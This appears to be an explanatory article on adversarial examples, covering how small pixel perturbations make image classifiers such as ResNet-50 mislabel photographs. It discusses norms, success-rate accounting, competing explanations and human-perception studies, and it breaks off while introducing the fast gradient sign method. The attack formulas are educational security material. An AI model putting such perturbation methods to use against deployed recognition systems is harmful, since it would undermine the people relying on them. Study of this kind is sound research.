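# How small pixel changes to a photograph make image recognition systems misclassify it

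## What does an image recognition system do with a photograph, and what counts as fooling it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A computer tunes the constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, on a large collection of labelled pictures. These classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but small changes to a photograph's pixel values, in the right pattern, can often change the label even though a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the set of changes is called a perturbation. The most reproduced example is an altered photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon".

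The running example is a colour photograph of a goldfish, 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Its owner submits it to a version of ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection. ResNet-50 is a classifier from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard test model. Many published experiments use a similar setup. For example, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) resized 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs to 224 by 224 and calculated perturbations on ResNet-50 that changed no colour value by more than 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

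### From file to label

A colour photograph stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. One step on that scale is called a grey level, a term that comes from black-and-white images but applies to each colour as well. The goldfish photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, so it consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which are the classifier's only input.

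Photographs are rarely the right size, so they need some preparation first. The documentation page for *resnet50* in PyTorch, a widely used software library that distributes trained copies of the model, lists the steps. The software resizes the picture to 256 pixels (232 for the newer of two sets of parameters), cuts out the central 224 by 224 square, and divides every value by 255 to put it between 0 and 1. Then it subtracts a fixed average for each colour and divides by a fixed spread. A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after the division by 255, and (0.502 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 0.07, after the last step. Researchers nearly always state the size of a perturbation on the scale from 0 to 1, before that last step, which is why they write budgets as fractions such as 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 grey levels. The photograph in the running case is already the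 right size, so it skips the resizing and cropping.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and compute a weighted sum at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a first layer that applies 64 filters, each 7 pixels square, in steps of two pixels, which produces a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Later layers shrink the grid to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the number of filters grows. The paper introduced shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output and make very deep networks much easier to train. The network averages each filter's output over the last grid, and a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores (logits), one per ImageNet category. The network has 25,557,032 parameters.

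A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a made-up classifier with only three classes gives the photograph scores of 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench and 1 for great white shark. These scores convert to probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the classifier labels the photograph "goldfish" because that class has the highest probability. The label doesn't show how close the scores were. If goldfish had scored 5.00 and tench 4.99, the label would still be "goldfish", but a small change that reversed their order would make it "tench".

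### Loss, gradient and decision boundary

The loss is a number for how wrong the output is, given a label $y$. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label:

$$L(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x).$$

At a probability of 0.87 for goldfish the loss is 0.14. At 0.10 it would be 2.30.

How the loss responds to each input number is what the gradient records. For the goldfish photograph it is a list of 150,528 slopes:

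$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{150528}}\right).$$

If the gradient's entry for one pixel's red value is 0.02, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.0002. But the gradient has 150,528 entries, and an attacker can change all the values at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture.

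Geometrically, each possible photograph is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is the set of images where the two scores tie and no other class scores higher:

$$z_a(x) = z_b(x).$$

A perturbation changes the label when it moves the photograph across a boundary between two labels. The scores change continuously as the pixels change, but the label switches abruptly at the boundary.

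### Other models and the usual datasets

Each filter in a convolutional network covers only neighbouring positions, so locality is built into the network's structure. The vision transformer has much less locality built in. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processed the patches much as a language model processes words (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). A 224 by 224 photograph gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, and each layer can combine information from any patch with any other.

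CLIP-style models do not use a fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Training adjusted both encoders until matching pairs had similar embeddings and mismatched pairs did not. To classify the goldfish photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures.

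Three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits in 10 classes, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in the 2012 version that most work uses, has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. The photographs vary in size, so classifiers commonly take 224 by 224 pixel crops, which have 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST image. A result measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

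### The attacker's problem

Write $x$ for the photograph, $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives it, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The attacker has to find a $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and every value of $x+\delta$ stays within the permitted range from 0 to 1. In practice the attacker usually looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss on the correct label as far as possible, and then checks whether the label has changed.

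This definition can count a corrected error as a successful attack. Suppose ResNet-50 had first mistaken the goldfish for a tench, and the perturbation changed the answer to "goldfish". The attack would meet the condition because the label changed. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out alternatives. One compares the new label with the true label of the altered picture, and another compares it with the true label of the original. All these definitions agree when the model first labels the photograph correctly and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, as in the running case. They can disagree on photographs that the model already gets wrong, which also complicate counting successful attacks.

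The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the perturbation. For $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ the formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and the other two norms in common use are simpler still. Take a perturbation that changes four colour values by +3, 0, −4 and 0 grey levels, and compare it with one that moves every value of the goldfish photograph by exactly 8. Both are made up for illustration, and the sizes are in grey levels except in the last row, which is a count.

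| Norm | What it measures | Changes of +3, 0, −4, 0 | All 150,528 values moved by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest single change | 4 | 8 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 5 | about 3,104 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 7 | 1,204,224 |
| L0 | Number of values changed | 2 | 150,528 |

Papers commonly divide the first three by 255, so that the L2 length in the last column becomes about 12.2. The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. An L2 budget of 3,104 grey levels allows the faint shift of 8 levels everywhere, but it also allows an attacker to turn 49 pixels from black to pure white, which anyone might notice. An L∞ budget of 8 rules that out. For L0, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, so their maximum for the goldfish photograph would be 50,176, not 150,528.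 They also concede that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. A budget therefore only approximates the requirement that a person see no difference.

The problem in this form goes back to two papers from 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published that year and posted online later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked two-class systems by following the gradient of the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They altered a handwritten 3 until a simple linear classifier took it for a 7, with a total change of at most 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels. The result only weakly resembled a 7. They also attacked software that detects malicious PDF files, a more practical target. The small neural networks they tried there looked harder to fool than linear classifiers, because the gradient was nearly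 zero over large regions, until they added a term that pulled the altered files towards typical harmless ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared in December 2013. They searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen label, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. They got AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, to label a series of altered photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while calculated perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

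Szegedy and colleagues produced their ostrich with a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and requires $f(x+\delta) = t$. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label. For the goldfish photograph, that leaves 999 possibilities, some of them other fish, so the untargeted task is easier. Published tests give targeted attacks more computation. Wang and colleagues, for example, allow 300 rounds of adjustment for a targeted attack and 10 for an untargeted one. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on which label is the target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one.

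The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's structure and parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. This is realistic for ResNet-50, since anyone can download its parameters as a 97.8-megabyte file. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden. Some attackers can still submit pictures and see the scores, or only the final label. Others have no contact with the victim model before submitting the finished photograph, so they calculate the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and rely on it transferring to the victim. Biggio and colleagues tried a version of this on their PDF detectors. They trained surrogates on 100 files labelled by the victim detector, and evaded that detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

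### Counting successes

One altered goldfish photograph doesn't show how often a model can be fooled, so researchers attack hundreds or thousands of photographs and report a rate. Clean accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly with no attack. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PyTorch lists 76.13% with the original training recipe and 80.858% with a newer one. Robust accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly both with no attack and under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that researchers instead run a particular attack and count the photographs the model still labels correctly, which gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have fooled the model on some of those too. If a published robust accuracy is 50%, the true figure could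 therefore be lower.

The attack success rate depends on which photographs are counted. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack changes 720 of those 800 to a wrong label while the other 200 stay wrong. If only the photographs first labelled correctly count, the success rate is 720/800 = 90%. If all 1,000 count and every wrong label after the attack is a success, it is 920/1,000 = 92%. By the second method, an attacker who changes nothing has a success rate of 20%. Carlini and Wagner make the same point about perturbation size: if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong label needs no change in 20% of cases.

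Under the first way of counting, the three measures fit together:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

If a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 90% of the photographs the model first classified correctly, robust accuracy is 0.80 × (1 − 0.90) = 8%, or 80 photographs out of 1,000. Using 92%, the share of all 1,000 photographs misclassified after the attack, as the success rate gives the wrong answer of 6.4%, because the formula requires a success rate measured only on photographs the model first classified correctly. *RobustBlack* (2024) gives a shortcut, success rate = 1 − robust accuracy, but only for a model with 100% clean accuracy.

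Published studies use different denominators to calculate an attack's success rate. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the number of images first labelled correctly. The formula in Wang and colleagues divides by the number of all adversarial examples, including any made from photographs the victim model would have got wrong anyway. A difference of a few points between two papers' success rates may mean nothing if the denominators aren't given.

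Using the correct formula to infer the success rate from the two accuracies can give too low a figure, because an alteration sometimes corrects a mistake. If 20 of the 200 photographs that were wrong at first were classified correctly after the attack, accuracy on the altered set would be 10% instead of 8%, and the inferred success rate would be 87.5% instead of 90%. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues found that the inferred rate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average. Their attacks were visible alterations, such as masks and colour changes, with no limit on size. A perturbation calculated to raise the loss on the true label should correct mistakes less often, so the gap is probably smaller for the attacks in the running case.

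Some papers report the median size of the perturbation needed to change the label instead of a success rate. This measure is reasonable, but it can't be compared with a success rate at a fixed budget, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists this mismatch among the reasons attacks are hard to compare. Whichever measure a paper uses, it should also state clean accuracy. A program that labelled every picture "goldfish" would have an attack success rate of zero, because no perturbation could change its answer, but it would be right about only one ImageNet validation photograph in a thousand. Real defences, such as adversarial training on perturbed images, lose far less accuracy than that, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be useless where attacks are rare.

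## Why can a change too small to see alter the label?

Szegedy and colleagues showed that an ordinary photograph often lies very close to a decision boundary, even when the classes on either side look quite different, as a goldfish and a tench do. Researchers first suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training pictures. They have since looked instead at how small changes add up, at the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and at the patterns that classifiers learn from their data.

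### Adding up many small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the first guess around and argued that networks are too linear. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by raising every value that has a positive weight by the full $\varepsilon$ and lowering every value that has a negative one. The score then moves by

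$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With $n$ weights that all have the same size $m$, this comes to $\varepsilon m n$. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by $\varepsilon$, most of the changes cancel out. The score then changes by zero on average, and typically by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ in either direction. The aligned change is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the random one, or about 388 times for the 150,528 values of the goldfish photograph.

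To illustrate the factor with made-up numbers, suppose $s$, the goldfish score minus the tench score, starts at 2 and every weight has a size of 0.001. With a budget of 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves $s$ by about 4.7, more than twice the change the attacker needs. A budget of 4 grey levels would be enough. Random noise with the same 8/255 budget typically moves $s$ by 0.012. To move it by 2, the noise would have to change each value by about 1,300 grey levels, which is impossible. This fits the weak effect of noise that Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.

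The factor of 388 is an upper limit. When the weights differ in size, the ratio is $\sum_i|w_i|$ divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This is always smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, and much smaller if a few pixels carry most of the weight.

The panda that a network labelled "gibbon" comes from the same paper. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each colour value in the photograph by the equivalent of one grey level, using the fast gradient sign method. This method treats the loss as linear around the photograph and takes a single step. Such a crude step should usually fail if networks are as nonlinear as people had assumed. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These tests changed pixel values by up to 0.25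 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 grey levels. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them.

Deep networks are partly linear by design. Many of their units output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged, because networks built from such units are easier to train. For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to images close to a stored template. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of the digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions the researchers tried had high error even on the training data.

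The argument explains very well why random noise is so much weaker than a calculated perturbation, but it doesn't show that bigger pictures must be easier to attack. The quantity $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of pixels only if the weights stay the same size. Suppose the owner enlarges the goldfish photograph to 448 by 448 by turning each pixel into a block of four identical ones. A linear classifier can give exactly the same scores as before with weights a quarter as large. The aligned perturbation then changes the score by the same amount as before, while the effect of random noise halves.

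In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", but proposed another based on the tilt of the decision boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation directly on real networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A network made of the units described above is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region every score is an exact weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every region along a straight line between two images, and applied it to lines from an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image to a perturbed version that the network got wrong.

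The lines crossed many regions, although the linear argument, taken literally, requires both ends of a line to lie in the same one. In one comparison, the median line towards an adversarial example crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. These crossings would hardly matter if the weights stayed much the same from one region to the next, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250%.

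They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. It is false as a literal claim about networks, so the factor of 388 can't be treated as a prediction for ResNet-50. But a gradient can be a very bad estimate of how fast the loss will rise and still point in a direction in which it does rise. The attack needs only such a direction, and it had succeeded on these images.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones for the same change in the input, so they were more linear. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are "too linear". The formula above suggests an explanation. A perfectly linear score is safe as long as $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ is smaller than the gap between the two classes, so its safety depends on how steep it is, and a score can be steep whether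 or not it bends. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust or only accompanies robustness.

### Could any classifier avoid the problem?

The linear argument covers only one way of building a classifier. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some kinds of data, even a perfect designer could not build a classifier that avoids adversarial examples.

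Their proof starts from an odd fact about spheres. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the northern hemisphere plus a strip 0.01 wide below the equator covers 50.5% of the surface. In $n$ dimensions, the share covered by a half sphere and everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $n$ = 150,528 and the same strip of 0.01, the share is more than 99.96%. Nearly the whole surface lies very close to the equator, wherever one draws it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Adding such a strip around a region of any other shape that covers at least half the sphere also takes in nearly the whole surface, because a half sphere gains the least from the strip.

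If a classifier assigns a label to every point on the sphere and "goldfish" covers at most half of it, the other labels cover at least half. Almost every point on the sphere is then close to a point with a label other than "goldfish". This includes almost every goldfish image, unless the goldfish images are concentrated in the tiny part of the sphere that is farther away.

Images do not lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for the cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Pick a goldfish image at random. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or an image with a different label lies within an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

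$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the highest density that goldfish images reach anywhere in the cube, relative to the density they would have if spread evenly over all possible images. The theorem guarantees nearby adversarial examples only when $U$ is not too large.

The theorem's guarantee depends on that condition. If goldfish images were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and an L2 budget of 1 would be enough to change the label of more than 99.9% of them. Spread equally over the photograph, that budget changes each value by less than one grey level. If goldfish images instead filled only half of the range of each pixel value, which is again a made-up case, $U$ would be 2 multiplied by itself 150,528 times. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until the L2 budget reached about 129, enough to change every value by about 85 grey levels,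 which anyone would see.

Real image classes are much more crowded than in this second case. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, whereas nearly all the images in the cube look like static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that real classes may have an infinite $U$, because they may lie on thin surfaces inside the cube. They replied that an attacker can first thicken the surface by adding a little random noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found in their 2026 work on image resolution that image classes are too localised for the theorem to apply.

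The choice of norm weakens the result further. The formula is the same for L∞ as for L2, and at an L∞ budget of 8/255 it gives a negative probability even when $U$ is 1, so it guarantees nothing for the budgets most experiments use. Shafahi and colleagues showed that the formula is nearly exact for some sets, so this weakness is not a flaw in their proof.

The theory does show that having more pixels doesn't by itself make an image easier to attack, which is often misunderstood. Shafahi and colleagues imagined enlarging MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical ones. They proved that this makes the problem no harder or easier for the best possible classifier, provided the L2 budget grows in step with the image. Ordinary training did produce classifiers that were easier to fool on the larger digits, which they attributed to the training. They then compared digits enlarged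 to 3,136 pixel values with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly as many, and found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than digits and therefore have a smaller $U$. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true value of $U$ for either dataset.

### Patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that much of a classifier's sensitivity to small pixel changes is a by-product of learning well. Training rewards a classifier for using anything in the picture that helps predict the label, and some of what helps may be too faint for people to notice.

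They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is a robust feature if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

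A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. For example, suppose goldfish photographs tended to contain a faint checkerboard pattern that raised or lowered each pixel value by 1 grey level, and tench photographs tended to contain the reverse pattern. A classifier could use the pattern to tell the two fish apart, but an attacker could turn one pattern into the other by changing each value by 2 grey levels.

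To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from an existing one. For each image, such as a photograph of a dog, they picked another class, such as cat. They calculated a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat, and stored the altered image with the label "cat". To a person, the new set would appear to contain dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

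The new network did far better than guessing, which would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. It should have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to disrupt one network. The table shows its accuracy on the normal test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
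| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The last row is the strongest evidence because all the dogs got the same new label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would give that wrong label to every dog in the test. The network still got 43.7% right. With random labels, the perturbation might have added a little visible information about the new class, and a follow-up by another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection is much weaker for the last row.

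In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 pictures so that they contained mainly the features that network relied on. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. The new network was somewhat resistant to attacks, even though it had not been trained on any. This suggests that a network's vulnerability depends on its data as well as its training method.

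"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows through experiments that some adversarial examples work through useful features. It acknowledges in a footnote that others may not, and cites Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing.

### Features and bugs

It was unclear how common each kind was until *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to tell them apart. The paper uses the term "adversarial bugs" for the second kind, which are weaknesses specific to one set of trained parameters and unconnected to any pattern in the data.

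Networks of the same design that start from different random parameters tend to learn similar decision boundaries. A perturbation that changes a real pattern in the data should therefore affect all of them, while one that exploits a bug should affect only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues therefore trained four extra copies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the copies' average output moved when they replaced an original image with its altered version. They divided this distance by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies respond as if the picture had really changed class, and a value near 0 means that they hardly respond.

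Among the attacks that succeeded with a budget of 1/255, 64.3% scored below 0.10 and so looked like bugs. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the weakest attacks often exploited a quirk of one network, while nearly every success at 8/255, the budget researchers use most, involved features that the copies shared.

Two further tests support the distinction. In the first, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with mislabelled images and got 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones, a little lower than Ilyas and colleagues had found. When they used perturbations designed not to affect the other copies, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. In the second test, they applied the mild cropping, rotation, flipping and colour changes from training to adversarial examples. Ordinary ones, made with a budget of 16/255, kept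 their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of those designed to affect a single network, 85.7% returned to the original label.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even if its parameters shift slightly. It cut the share of apparent bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L∞ change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, or about 3 grey levels. In an adversarially trained network, the average change needed was 0.051, or 13 grey levels.

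The measure counts anything the copies share as a feature of the data, but five networks with the same design and training could also share a blind spot that comes from the design. The experiments with mislabelled images make that less likely to be the main explanation. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds. They tested only CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, so the budget at which features start to dominate could be different for an ImageNet photograph such as the goldfish.

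### Do people respond to these perturbations too?

If perturbations contain real information about the wrong class, people might pick up some of it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Each volunteer saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers calculated the perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels. People can notice changes of this size on a screen, but with enough time they generally still name the right animal.

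Most volunteers made more mistakes on the altered pictures: 29 of 35 with cats and dogs, 19 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. Any disturbance might cause more mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures to which they had added the same perturbation upside down. The volunteers made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, although for spiders and snakes the difference was only borderline significant. In another test, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, a volunteer might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered by up to 40 grey levels towards "dog". The volunteers chose the perturbation's target class more often than they would have by chance.

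Several of the same researchers later pointed out problems with this design. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points, and noted that such a large perturbation might simply cover up useful parts of the picture. With unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, people still made errors 13.5% of the time with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control, which suggests that covering up played some part.

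Their new experiments set the maximum pixel change at between 2 and 16 grey levels, had no time limit, and involved about 390 people each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In some trials the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, and the researchers had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices matched the networks' roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the size of the permitted change. The effect was small and appeared only when the obvious content of the picture couldn't settle the question, and it didn't make anyone mistake one object for another.

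Studies of more conspicuous images disagree more sharply. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often guess which label a machine gave to images ranging from television static to altered photographs. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. They suggested that people had been making educated guesses from superficial clues such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing two versions of one photograph, so their study is better evidence that people are slightly sensitive to the perturbations themselves.

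### Where the explanations meet and where they part

The linear and feature explanations are compatible. Learning gives weight to whatever predicts the label, including faint patterns, and the sum $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ measures how much an attacker gains by shifting all of them at once. Both explanations imply that two images separated by a small L∞ or L2 distance can be far apart for the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues derived this exactly for a simple case with two bell-shaped classes, where the vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one derived from the data. Like the linear argument, the geometric theorem uses the idea that a tiny change per pixel can be a big change overall.

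The explanations differ on whether the problem can be fixed. Under the theorem's assumptions, every classifier is vulnerable, however it is trained. The other explanations allow for a classifier that ignores faint patterns, but the feature explanation implies that ignoring them will usually reduce accuracy, because they help to classify ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network, for instance, labelled 87.8% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary one. Removing bugs should reduce accuracy little, if at all, since they don't help to classify anything.

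The explanations also differ on whether the altered goldfish photograph would fool a second ResNet-50 trained from a new random start. It should fail if the perturbation exploits a bug, but should often succeed if it exploits a feature that both networks use. The linear explanation also predicts success if the two networks have learned similar weights. The geometric theorem predicts neither result, because it guarantees only that each network has some adversarial example near the photograph, not that the same one fools both.

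## How is the perturbation calculated when the model is known?

An attacker who has downloaded a model such as ResNet-50 can calculate the gradient of its loss, and the standard white-box methods all start from this gradient. They differ in how often they recalculate it, and in whether they keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit or look for the smallest one that causes a misclassification.

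### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, calculates the gradient only once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The attacker first runs the photograph through the network and computes the loss for the correct label, "goldfish". A second pass, called backpropagation, works backwards through the layers from the loss to the pixels and produces the gradient, which contains a slope for each pixel value. The sign function then replaces positive slopes with +1 and negative slopes with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Multiplying these signs by ε, the largest change permitted, gives the change to each pixel value. The attacker adds these changes to the photograph, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

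Discarding the size of the slopes does not weaken the attack if the loss is linear around the photograph. In that case, by the earlier linear argument, moving every value the full distance is the best an attacker can do within an L∞ budget. The formula in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an early collection of attack software, lacks the sign function. As written, it describes a different attack, in which steep slopes produce large changes and ε no longer limits any of them.

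A classifier with four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. All its numbers are made up. It computes the score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and answers "goldfish" if the score is positive and "tench" if it is negative. The picture is $x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40)$, the weights are $w = (2, -3, 1.5, -1)$, and the constant $b$, called the bias, is −1. The score is

$$s = 2(0.50) - 3(0.20) + 1.5(0.80) - 1(0.40) - 1 = 0.20,$$

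and the probability of "goldfish" is $1/(1+e^{-0.20})$, or about 0.55. The loss is $-\ln 0.55$, about 0.60. For this kind of classifier, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Each slope therefore has the opposite sign to its weight, and with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, each pixel moves against the sign of its weight.

| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Slope of the loss | Change | New value |
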